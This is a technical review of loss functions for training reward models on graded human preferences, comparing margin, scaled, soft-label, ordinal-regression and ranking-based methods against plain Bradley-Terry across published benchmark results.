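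The scaled loss is just as sensitive to the choice of weights. Suppose a 75% majority slightly prefers A and a 25% minority strongly prefers B. With weights of 1 for slight preferences and 3 for strong ones, A's predicted chance of being preferred is 50%. If the strong weight is 10 instead, it falls to 23%. The annotation guidelines don't specify whether "much better" means three times or ten times as much as "slightly better".

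Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, criticize all three losses on these grounds. They call soft-label targets arbitrary, giving 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades as an example. They also object that the losses have no underlying model of how annotators choose a grade, and that developers must retune the numbers whenever the scale changes. They propose learning the cut-offs between grades from data instead.

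Their objection about the missing model isn't quite right for a single fixed margin, because such a margin matches the win formula in Rao and Kupper's model of ties. That model can also be used to choose the margin. Chen and colleagues assume that evenly matched responses tie half the time, which gives a margin of log 3, about 1.10. An annotation project that allows ties could check this assumption.

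The objection does hold once the margin varies with the grade. A response that leads by more than 3 also leads by more than 2 and by more than 1, so the events behind the three grades overlap. At a gap of 3, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning at grade 3, 73% at grade 2 and 88% at grade 1. These add up to 211%, so they can't be the probabilities of three separate grades.

Soft-label targets are easier to check than margins or weights because each target estimates how often a preference of that strength would hold if the pair were judged again. Developers could collect repeat judgments on some pairs and compare the results with the targets. In the small repeat test described earlier, only 73.9% of the "much better" choices held, so a target of 0.95 would have been far too high for that data.

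## Do fixed margins and weights beat plain Bradley-Terry?

Fixed margins and weights have not beaten plain Bradley-Terry by much so far. In the published comparisons, a fixed margin changes accuracy by about one percentage point, sometimes for the worse. The scaled loss does slightly better, with results from 0.4 points below plain Bradley-Terry to 1.6 points above it. Differences this small are hard to separate from chance, because the published tables give one score for each loss and no spread over repeated runs.

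### Margins at Meta

Meta tested margins on the helpfulness reward model for Llama 2. It trained one version with the plain loss and two with margins, then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from its own annotators.

| Margins, from strongest to weakest grade | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
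| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Both sets of margins raised overall accuracy by about half a point, with the largest gains on "significantly better" pairs. This is expected from the gradient. When the model gives two responses the same score, the plain loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.50 for every grade. The larger set of margins raises this to 0.95 for the strongest grade and to 0.88 and 0.73 for the next two, and leaves it at 0.50 for the weakest. Near a tie, the margin loss works much like a scaled loss that gives the strongest grade about twice the weight of the weakest.

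A small real benefit from margins seems more likely than not, because accuracy rose under both settings in all three grades that had a margin. But the overall gain could still be chance. Accuracy on pairs in the weakest grade, which had a margin of zero in every version, rose by 0.5 points with the small margins and fell by 0.2 with the large ones. Both margin versions were also compared with the same plain run, so an unusually low score in that run would make both look good.

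It is less clear how useful the gain is. Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the assistant. But as the Llama 2 models improved, annotators marked a growing share of pairs "negligibly better / unsure", the one grade where the larger margins slightly lowered accuracy.

The margins also pushed scores on the test set toward the extremes, into two separate clusters, and larger margins had a stronger effect. This fits the overshoot calculated earlier, in which a margin of 3 turns 75% support into a predicted 98%. Meta warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a shift in scores.

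In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) tried the same loss on data without human grades. They had GPT-4 grade pairs from Anthropic-HH on a four-level scale much like Meta's. With margins, accuracy rose from 60.77% to 61.68% on the dataset's test set and from 64.26% to 65.56% on the pairs GPT-4 graded.

Part of that gain may come from GPT-4 checking the human labels rather than from preference strength. People had already chosen the winners, so when GPT-4 gives the human choice a low grade, the pair gets a small margin and has less influence. The gain is also small compared with the effect of the underlying model, since a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model reached 71.68% on the same test set.

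Meta itself later dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. This is plausible because, with enough comparisons, a model trained without the margin learns which kinds of response usually win, and accuracy measures only whether it picks the winner.

However, Meta kept using grades. Llama 3's annotators still marked each preference on a four-level scale, and Meta trained the reward model only on pairs marked "better" or "significantly better". This filter is equivalent to a scaled loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. After filtering, a margin would add little information about strength, because the two remaining grades would have similar margins (2 and 3 under Meta's larger settings).

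### Margins and weights on the same data

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the plain, margin and scaled losses. They trained reward models on the graded HelpSteer2 pairs, starting either from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or from a version of it they had already trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, where the overall score is the average of four categories.

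| Start | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Rating-trained | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Rating-trained | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
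| Rating-trained | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss beat the plain loss by about a point, whichever of the two models training started from. The rating-trained model already scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons, and only the scaled loss improved on that score.

The ratings helped about as much as the weights. Adding them raised the plain loss's score from 91.5 to 92.7, the same score the scaled loss got without them. Since the difference between two ratings closely tracks the preference grade, some of this gain may also come from information about preference strength. If so, strength can be useful even when the comparison loss doesn't include it.

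A one-point lead on RewardBench depends on few examples. Chat-Hard has 456 pairs, so the scaled loss's 3.2-point lead there when training starts from the language model amounts to about 15 pairs. An overall score near 92 has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points from sampling alone. Testing two models on the same pairs cancels some of that error, but random differences between training runs add to it.

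The tuning adds more uncertainty. For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, which control the size of each training step. They evaluated up to four saved versions of the model from each run and reported the best RewardBench score. Each reported score is therefore the highest of up to twelve on the same benchmark used to compare the losses. This probably inflates all the scores without favoring one loss, because every loss had the same number of tries.

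The range of learning rates is more of a problem. When training started from the language model, the plain loss did best at the highest rate tried and might have improved further at a higher one, while the margin and scaled losses did best in the middle of the range.

The weights probably did not act as a hidden increase in the learning rate. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 enlarge the average gradient, but the training algorithm, AdamW, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. A uniform increase therefore mostly cancels out, leaving only the ratios between the pairs' weights to affect training.

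Wang and colleagues came close to repeating a run when they found that 42 HelpSteer2 prompts overlapped with RewardBench, removed them, and retrained their 93.7 model. The retrained model scored 93.3. The removed prompts made up only 0.42% of the data, and many shared just a stock opening with a test prompt, so much of the 0.4-point drop is probably ordinary variation between runs. The drop is almost half the size of the scaled loss's lead.

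### Do the assistants improve?

Wang and colleagues also built the three losses into DPO. Language models judged the resulting assistants on three benchmarks. Brackets give the standard error for AlpacaEval and the 95% interval for Arena Hard.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.22 | 38.1 (0.9) | 55.7 (52.8 to 58.4) |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 (1.7) | 52.8 (50.1 to 55.5) |
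| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 (1.7) | 52.6 (49.9 to 55.4) |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 (1.7) | 52.9 (50.5 to 56.0) |

On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, the three versions differ by 0.3 points, about a tenth of the uncertainty on either side of each score. All three also score below the model they started from. The differences on AlpacaEval are also well within the error.

Wang and colleagues rank the scaled version first and take this as a sign that modelling preference strength matters. The evidence is weak, because the scaled version's only sizeable lead is on MT-Bench, which has 160 prompts and which they also used to choose between checkpoints.

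They trained further assistants with reinforcement learning, mainly with their best reward model, which used the scaled loss. With that reward model, the assistant scored 58.6 on Arena Hard when trained with PPO and 85.0 when trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, so the choice of algorithm can make a very large difference. A PPO run with an older reward model, trained on HelpSteer2's ratings, scored 49.3, but the two reward models differ in their training data as well as their loss. No run used a plain Bradley-Terry reward model, so these results can't show whether the scaled loss produced a better assistant.

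### Widening every gap

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, compared plain Bradley-Terry with seven other losses on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

| Loss | Difference from plain Bradley-Terry | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | None | 93.8 |
| Temperature-adjusted | Divides every reward gap by a constant | 93.7 |
| Focal | Gives more weight to pairs with a small or negative gap | 93.6 |
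| Focal with penalty | Reduces the weight only of pairs the model ranks correctly | 93.4 |
| Hinge | Has no pull once the gap reaches a fixed margin | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | Replaces the logarithm with another curve | 92.9 |
| Margin mean squared error | Pulls every gap toward the same fixed size | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Pushes chosen scores up and rejected scores down separately | 87.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the plain loss strikes the best balance across the four categories. But none of the alternatives uses preference grades. The hinge loss, for example, applies the same margin to a spelling correction as to the removal of a dangerous instruction. The experiment is evidence against treating every pair as a strong preference, but it doesn't test whether distinguishing strong preferences from weak ones would help.

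The top of the ranking is also very close. Plain Bradley-Terry leads the focal loss by 0.2 points because of the Chat category, where its 1.5-point lead amounts to about five pairs. The temperature-adjusted loss trails by the same 1.5 points in Chat, although it differs from plain Bradley-Terry only in dividing every score gap by a constant. The network can cancel that constant by scaling its scores, so with ideal training, models trained with either loss would rank responses identically. A lead this small can evidently come from training details that have nothing to do with preferences.

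### Newer tests on smaller models

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, compared the losses on two smaller models, with separately tuned learning rates. Their 80,000 training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a collection of open datasets. The table shows average RewardBench scores.

| Loss | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.25 | 75.24 |
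| Margin | 71.23 | 74.15 |
| Scaled | 72.53 | 74.84 |

The published average for the plain Llama model is 75.24, but its four category scores average 74.70. The averages in every other row match their category scores. On Llama, the scaled loss is 0.4 points behind the plain loss if the published average is correct, or 0.1 ahead if the category scores are. In either case, the margin loss is behind the plain loss on both models.

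Xie and colleagues suspect that the margin loss overfitted noisy strength data. Combining datasets may have made this worse, because the same difference in strength may not mean the same thing in each source. The scaled loss depends less on the exact size of each number, which may be why it performed better. It has beaten the margin loss by 0.7 to 1.3 points in all four comparisons, two on HelpSteer2 and two here. The results of either loss against plain Bradley-Terry are less consistent.

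The main subject of Xie and colleagues' paper is a different imbalance between pairs. For the weights in the linear layer that produces the score, the size of the gradient is

(1 − σ(Δ)) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

where h is the hidden state at the end of a response and the double bars measure the distance between the two. If the network represents two responses almost identically, the pair has little effect on these weights, even when the model ranks it wrongly. Plain Bradley-Terry therefore counts every pair equally in the loss but not in the size of the update.

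This imbalance doesn't follow preference strength. A refusal and a harmful answer usually have very different hidden states, while a working program and a copy with one fatal bug may have nearly the same one. An annotator could reasonably grade the preferred response "much better" in either pair. To correct the imbalance, Xie and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the average distance between hidden states in recent training, divided by the pair's own distance.

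Their correction needs no grades, and it raised the scores to 73.57 on Gemma and 76.96 on Llama, above both strength-based losses. On Gemma, adding strength weights to the correction gave 73.36 and adding margins gave 72.30, so neither improved on the correction alone. That comparison used only one small model and strength data of uncertain quality, but future tests of the scaled loss should include this correction as a baseline.

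Role-play data gives a more favourable result for weights. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares the plain and scaled losses on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scaled loss raised the overall score from 63.5 to 64.2 with role-play data alone, and from 66.3 to 67.9 with general preference data added. This score averages pairwise accuracy with three measures of whether the model ranks good responses at the top and bad ones at the bottom. In training, the scaled loss probably gives the most weight to pairs that contrast good responses with bad ones, so the test suits it unusually well.

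### Data matters more than the loss

The choice of training data changes these scores much more than the loss does. Using the plain loss and the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, Liu and colleagues scored 88.1 on RewardBench with an earlier public mixture of about 700,000 pairs. Their selection of 378,000 pairs raised the score to 92.6, and filtering it to about 80,000 raised it to 93.8. In the role-play experiment, adding general data raised the plain model's score by 2.8 points, four times the gain from adding weights when training on role-play data alone.

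Filtering also mattered in HelpSteer2. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs with widely spread labels, the score of their scaled-loss model fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Averaging all the labels for each pair instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3. Selecting labels carefully therefore improved the score at least as much as switching from the plain to the scaled loss. Because the weights were tested on unusually clean grades, they may help less on noisier ones.

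Test contamination mattered less than one might fear. The original Skywork data shared 5,402 prompts with RewardBench. After Liu and colleagues removed most of the overlap and retrained, the Gemma model's score rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Contamination is also less of a problem when comparing losses within one experiment, where they all use the same data, than when comparing results between papers.

The source of the labels can also distort comparisons between papers. Wang and colleagues' best model came within 2.2 points of the Skywork model on the parts of Chat-Hard with human labels, but was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the parts labelled by GPT-4. They suggest the Skywork model had an advantage because GPT-4 had labelled some of its training data.

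### What developers use

In October 2024, two of the strongest open reward models on RewardBench used different losses. Wang and colleagues' model scored 94.1 with the scaled loss, but they also extrapolated its weights, a step they did not try with the other losses. The Skywork model scored 93.8 with plain Bradley-Terry. The two models also differed in data and base model, so the 0.3-point gap is not evidence for either loss.

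Plain Bradley-Terry remains the usual choice. According to Lambert, most developers discard preference strength, reducing graded preferences to a chosen and a rejected response.

One practical advantage of the plain Bradley-Terry loss is that it works on pairs without human grades of preference strength, which many training pairs lack. Language models wrote almost three quarters of the 2024 Skywork pairs, and another reward model picked the winners. The 26 million pairs in the dataset's successor also depend mostly on automatic filtering or labelling. To use a margin or scaled loss on such pairs, a model would first have to estimate how strong each preference is.

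## Can the meaning of each grade be learned from data?

Hand-set margins and weights depend on a developer's guess about what each grade means. Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings, instead estimates those meanings from the labels. When Afsharrad and colleagues applied it to reward models, the best version scored about two points higher on average than the margin and scaled losses. The lead is uncertain because they trained only once per setting.

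### From a reward gap to a grade

Ordinal regression uses cut-offs to divide the range of possible reward gaps into bands, one for each grade. The HelpSteer scale has seven grades, including zero, and so six cut-offs. The band around zero means "about equal", and the band above the highest cut-off means that response A is much better than response B.

Annotators' judgments are noisy, so a pair with a gap in one band can still get a neighbouring grade. The model assumes the same logistic noise as Bradley-Terry. If Δ is A's score minus B's, the chance that the grade falls below a cut-off c is σ(c − Δ). The probability of a particular grade is then the difference between two logistic values:

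P(grade) = σ(upper cut-off − Δ) − σ(lower cut-off − Δ)

The first term is 1 for the highest grade, and the second is 0 for the lowest. The probabilities of all the grades sum to 1, which isn't true under the margin loss when its margin varies with the grade.

Suppose the cut-offs are −4, −2.5, −1, 1, 2.5 and 4, and the gap is 1.5. "A slightly better" covers the band from 1 to 2.5, so its probability is σ(1) − σ(−0.5), or about 35%. The table shows each grade's probability at three gaps.

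| Grade | Band | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1.5 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | Below −4 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| B better | −4 to −2.5 | 5.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| B slightly better | −2.5 to −1 | 19.3% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| About equal | −1 to 1 | 46.2% | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| A slightly better | 1 to 2.5 | 19.3% | 35.4% | 25.8% |
| A better | 2.5 to 4 | 5.8% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| A much better | Above 4 | 1.8% | 7.6% | 26.9% |

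The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded grade. Its pull on the gap has a simple form:

pull = P(a lower grade than the recorded one) − P(a higher grade)

If the annotator chose "A slightly better" and the gap is 1.5, the model assigns 38% probability to lower grades and 27% to higher ones, so training widens the gap with a pull of 0.11. At a gap of 3 the pull is −0.50, and training narrows the gap. The soft-label loss also narrows gaps that are too wide for the grade, but with a target of 0.75 its pull never goes below −0.25, while this model's pull approaches −1 as the gap grows.

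A single "slightly better" label fits best at a gap of 1.75, the middle of its band, but a single "much better" label still has no finite best gap, because its band has no upper limit.

Training adjusts the scores and the cut-offs together. If annotators choose "much better" more often than the model predicts, the highest cut-off tends to fall, so a smaller score gap is enough for that grade. Afsharrad and colleagues keep the cut-offs in order by expressing the distances between them as exponentials, which are always positive.

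They present this as the first principled framework for training reward models on graded preferences, but the statistics are much older. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) credits Alan Agresti with adapting ordinal regression to graded comparisons in 1992. With three grades and symmetric cut-offs, the model is the same as Rao and Kupper's model of ties, which Chen and colleagues used in DPO.

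Cattelan gives an example of a learned cut-off from a study of 303 students in Vienna, who compared universities in pairs and could answer "no preference". In a model with normal rather than logistic noise, the estimated cut-off was 0.153 (standard error 0.007). That implies a 12% chance of a "no preference" answer when two universities are equally attractive.

### What near-ties add

With the middle band, training can also use pairs that have no clear winner. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows that forcing annotators to choose can make the fitted gaps too small. Suppose the true gap is log 3, about 1.10, and the cut-offs for a tie are log 3 above and below zero. A then wins 50% of comparisons, B wins 10%, and 40% are ties. If annotators have to choose and settle the ties at random, A wins 70%, and plain Bradley-Terry fits a gap of only 0.85.

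Afsharrad and colleagues appear to have kept the near-ties in HelpSteer2. One of their tests used 8,677 training pairs and 448 test pairs, and the total of 9,125 matches the size of the dataset before Wang and colleagues removed the pairs whose average rounded to zero. A scaled loss would exclude those pairs by giving them a weight of zero, and a margin loss could use them only if each had a winner. Some of ordinal regression's advantage could therefore come from having about 2,000 more usable pairs, rather than from learning the cut-offs.

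### Why the cut-offs need a penalty

The loss so far does not fix the scale of the scores. Suppose a pair graded "slightly better" has a score gap of 1.75, in the middle of that grade's band from 1 to 2.5. The model gives the recorded grade a probability of 36%. Multiplying every score and cut-off by 4 moves the gap to 7 and the band to 4–10, and the probability rises to 91% because the band is wider but the noise is unchanged.

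Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair already lies in the correct band, this kind of scaling always lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the scale grows. No finite solution therefore minimizes the loss. Contradictory labels on similar pairs would normally prevent a perfect fit, but a large network can memorize them, especially when it is trained on the same data eight times, as it was here.

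They therefore add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared cut-offs. Without it, the cut-offs and scores kept growing during training, but with λ at 0.1 or 1, both settled. The penalty acts on the cut-offs and limits the scores only indirectly. If the score gap of a pair with a middle grade grew while the cut-offs stayed put, the pair would leave the band for its grade. In principle, the penalty doesn't limit the gap for a pair graded "much better", but those gaps stayed small too. On held-out pairs, chosen responses scored about 0 to 2 and rejected ones about −1 to −2.

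Developers also still have to choose the strength of the penalty, λ, by hand. The penalty pulls the cut-offs toward zero, so their final positions depend on λ as well as on how annotators use the grades. Afsharrad and colleagues chose values between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset. At 0.1, the cut-offs moved in sudden steps separated by stable periods, and they excluded models saved during the steps because those models' scores were less reliable.

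### When symmetric cut-offs make sense

The cut-offs in the worked example are symmetric, so the band for "B better" mirrors the band for "A better". Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the cut-offs must be symmetric if swapping the responses changes only the sign of the grade. Symmetry halves the number of cut-offs to learn, from six to three.

They suggest that real annotators might break the symmetry, for example by being more reluctant to endorse a response strongly than to criticize one strongly. This argument is weak for comparisons, because calling A much better than B is the same judgment as calling B much worse than A. A preference for the first or second position is a more plausible cause of asymmetry, and HelpSteer2 annotators did favour the second response slightly. Symmetry is still the sensible default, because a reward model shouldn't learn that preference and developers can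 remove it from the training data by randomly swapping the responses and reversing the grade to match.

### Does it improve accuracy?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested each resulting reward model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which gives 12 settings for each loss.

They tried symmetric and asymmetric ordinal regression, as well as an all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for every cut-off that the gap is on the wrong side of. The table shows their results averaged across the six combinations of model and dataset.

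| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Settings with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | 63.8 | 78.5 | 7 |
| Scaled | 62.0 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Margin | 62.8 | 75.4 | 1 |
| All-threshold | 60.7 | 75.3 | 1 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 60.1 | 75.1 | 0 |
| Soft-label | 59.9 | 73.8 | 1 |

Symmetric ordinal regression is clearly the strongest method. It beat the scaled loss in 9 of the 12 settings and the margin loss in 9, with one tie. But learning the cut-offs isn't enough on its own to beat these losses, since the other two methods that learn them did worse than both on average.

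The all-threshold loss may have had an unfair disadvantage. Its printed formula puts "about equal" in the same band as "slightly better" for the first response, and puts no grade in the band above the highest cut-off. If the code has the same mistake, the result is weak evidence of how well the method works.

It is harder to explain why the asymmetric version did poorly. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. But the two versions differ by only three numbers in a network with billions, and if preferences are symmetric, six free cut-offs should end up close to the symmetric solution. Instead, the asymmetric version did worse than the symmetric one in 10 settings, once by 7.9 points. Unstable training seems a likelier cause than a small error in three cut-offs, and it could also affect the other comparisons.

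The researchers trained each combination once, with the same random seed, and the 12 settings come from only six trained models per loss, each tested twice. They also tuned λ for each model and dataset in the ordinal methods. However, they chose among saved models by accuracy on validation data, not on the benchmarks.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the main tables leave out the plain Bradley-Terry loss. They compare ordinal regression with other ways of using grades, but don't show whether using grades helped at all. In earlier experiments, the margin and scaled losses sometimes did worse than the plain loss, so ordinal regression could beat them and still be no better than the plain loss.

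Plain Bradley-Terry appears only in a separate error analysis, with Llama trained on HelpSteer2. It ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, against 282 for symmetric ordinal regression, whose errors were also much smaller. A 35% reduction would be a large improvement, but the count doesn't match the main results. 282 errors among 2,985 pairs is an accuracy of 90.6%, while the main table reports an average of 84.3% for the same model, data and loss. That average weights the four categories equally despite their different sizes, but this isn't enough to explain the difference. The error analysis must have used a different saved model or a different set of pairs, so it can't supply the Bradley-Terry result missing from the main tables.

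Learning the cut-offs also did not remove the preference for elaborate style that RM-Bench tests. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted, the symmetric version's accuracy ranged from 29% to 49% across six cases, always below the 50% expected from random choice.

### Training on corrupted labels

Afsharrad and colleagues also ran two tests of the symmetric version with Llama in which they deliberately corrupted the HelpSteer2 grades. In one test, they moved a share of the grades up or down by one step. In the other, they replaced a share with random grades. The table shows average accuracy.

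| Share of labels corrupted | One step: RewardBench | One step: RM-Bench | Random: RewardBench | Random: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

They call the one-step corruption a "systematic shift" and conclude that the cut-offs absorb annotators' consistent biases. But the direction of each step was random, so there was no consistent bias to absorb. A real test would have some annotators overuse "much better" and others underuse it. One shared set of cut-offs couldn't correct both groups. Cattelan describes models with cut-offs that vary from person to person, which would suit that problem better.

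The one-step corruption also never turns a preference for A into a preference for B, since it can only change "slightly better" to "about equal" or "better". The result therefore suggests that these accuracy scores depend little on the exact grade. This is reassuring about noisy labels, but it weakens the case that ordinal regression is accurate because it models preference strength precisely. It doesn't show that strength is useless, because strong and weak preferences remain partly distinguishable after a one-step change.

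Random grades did more damage because they can reverse the winner. When 25% of labels are random, about 11% of the pairs that had a winner now have the wrong one. At this noise level, accuracy matched the clean-data result on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance as matching the clean data. They didn't run these tests on any other loss, so the results can't show that ordinal regression resists noise better than plain Bradley-Terry does.

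The results for one-step corruption also give a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.8 points when the corrupted share went from 75% to 100%. More corruption shouldn't help, so most of that rise is probably variation between runs. The rise is about twice the symmetric version's average lead over the scaled loss.

### The wisdom of the crowd

A different theory, from *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), keeps the numbers fixed but defines what they must mean. It treats each grade as a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a certain win for A. It assumes that these numbers are unbiased, meaning that for any pair, the average over annotators equals the share of the population that prefers A. Individual answers can be far off, provided the errors cancel. Liu, Pan and colleagues compare this to a crowd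 guessing the weight of an ox, where the average guess can be accurate even if few people come close.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A and the available grades are 0, 0.5 and 1. The assumption holds if 40% of annotators answer 0.5 and 60% answer 1, since the average grade is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8.

With such labels, the average soft-label loss is the same for any set of grades, because it depends on the labels only through their mean. Unlimited data would therefore produce the same reward model with two grades or twenty. Finer grades help when data is limited, because they tend to bring each label closer to the true share. The table uses the same pair, with 80% support for A, and assumes that annotators choose between the two grades nearest to 0.8.

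| Available grades | How annotators answer | Variance of a label |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 20% answer 0, 80% answer 1 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 40% answer 0.5, 60% answer 1 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 80% answer 0.75, 20% answer 1 | 0.01 |
| Any number (the "oracle") | Everyone answers 0.8 | 0 |

Noisier labels give a model more random variation to fit by mistake. Liu and colleagues make this precise with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. They prove that finer unbiased grades lower this complexity, which tightens the bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. A tighter bound is a reason to expect better accuracy, but doesn't guarantee it.

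Their experiment agrees with the theory. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the true preference probabilities, and the researchers then drew labels at four levels of detail. They trained smaller Llama and Gemma reward models on the labels, with five runs each. This is the accuracy on test data from a different source:

| Feedback | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
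| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Oracle | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle grade. Going from two levels to three raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on both models, but going from three to five added 0.8 points on Llama and nothing on Gemma. Including some tied pairs also improved training. If human labels behave the same way, an annotation project would gain more from allowing ties than from dividing "better" into finer grades.

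These gains are larger than any shown on human data with a fixed margin or weight, but the experiment made the labels unbiased by construction. It also divided the large model's reward gaps by 20/3 before converting them to probabilities, so a gap of 6.7 points meant only a 73% chance of winning. This made binary labels very noisy, leaving a lot of noise for finer grades to remove. The experiment confirms that finer grades help when labels are unbiased, but it didn't test whether human labels are unbiased.

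### When the assumption fails

Human grades would be unbiased only if annotators used them to report what share of people would prefer a response. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators to choose "slightly better" when they think 75% of the population would prefer the response. The HelpSteer guidelines instead define the grade by the size of the difference between the two responses. Correcting a spelling mistake makes a response only slightly better, but nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version, so a value of 0.75 would be far too low.

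In the HelpSteer3 test by Khorasani and colleagues, the hidden annotator agreed with the others on the winner 96% of the time even when the others gave weak grades. The dataset's filtering inflates that figure, but it still doesn't support treating a weak grade as 75%.

Careful annotators can break the assumption too. If 60% of people prefer A and the grades are 0, 0.5 and 1, an annotator who knows this would naturally round to 0.5. If everyone does so, the average is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The average is accurate only if annotators' answers vary in the right proportions. Here, one in five would have to answer 1 while the rest answer 0.5. Some people also avoid parts of a scale, as Cattelan notes, which shifts the average if others don't compensate.

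Averaging can't remove an error that annotators share. If most of them mistake length for quality, more labels or finer grades will only measure the mistake more precisely. More fundamentally, Ghafouri and colleagues object that some annotators have no stable preference about a pair and answer only because the task requires it. The average of such answers may not reflect anything the population wants.

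Ordinal regression doesn't need unbiased numbers, but its assumption about noise fails on polarized pairs. If half the annotators call A much better and half call B much better, the best-fitting gap is zero. With the cut-offs in the worked example, the model would predict "about equal" 46% of the time and each strong grade less than 2% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a more flexible model that predicts a distribution of quality for each response instead of a single score. But when the split comes from users who need different answers, a wider distribution doesn't identify which answer suits which user.

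## Can strength be learned without asking for a grade?

A reward model can learn preference strength without grades if some other signal shows which preferences in its training data are stronger. But so far, agreement among annotators is the only such signal that has clearly improved a reward model on real text, and it requires several labels per pair. The two main methods use only the order of strengths, so nobody has to assign a number to "much better".

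### Ranking comparisons by strength

In ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues use a signal such as response time to rank comparisons by preference strength. If the signal is response time, the fastest choice ranks as the strongest preference. They rank comparisons only within groups where the signal should mean the same thing throughout, such as all the comparisons by one annotator, so that a fast reader's choices don't all count as strong. At the bottom of each ranking they add an anchor, an imaginary comparison with a reward gap fixed at zero.

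They then fit the list with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks: the top item first, then the best of the rest, and so on. The chance of picking a comparison is proportional to exp(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap between its chosen and rejected responses. For a group of three, from strongest to weakest, the probability of the ranking is

P = exp(Δ₁) / (exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) + exp(Δ₃) + 1) × exp(Δ₂) / (exp(Δ₂) + exp(Δ₃) + 1) × exp(Δ₃) / (exp(Δ₃) + 1)

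The 1 in each denominator is the anchor, because exp(0) = 1. The loss is −log P.

If the group holds only one comparison, only the last factor, σ(Δ), remains, so the loss is the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can therefore mix pairs that have a strength signal with pairs that don't by putting each pair without a signal in its own group.

Suppose one annotator took 3, 6 and 12 seconds over three comparisons, and the model currently gives those comparisons gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5. As before, a positive pull means training widens the gap.

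| Response time | Reward gap | Pull under plain Bradley-Terry | Pull under ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 6 seconds | 1 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 12 seconds | 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.06 |

Plain training widens the smallest gap fastest, making the three gaps more alike, while ResponseRank widens the largest gap fastest. Unlike the margin and scaled losses, ResponseRank can also narrow the gap of a correctly ranked pair, as it does here for the pair with the slowest response.

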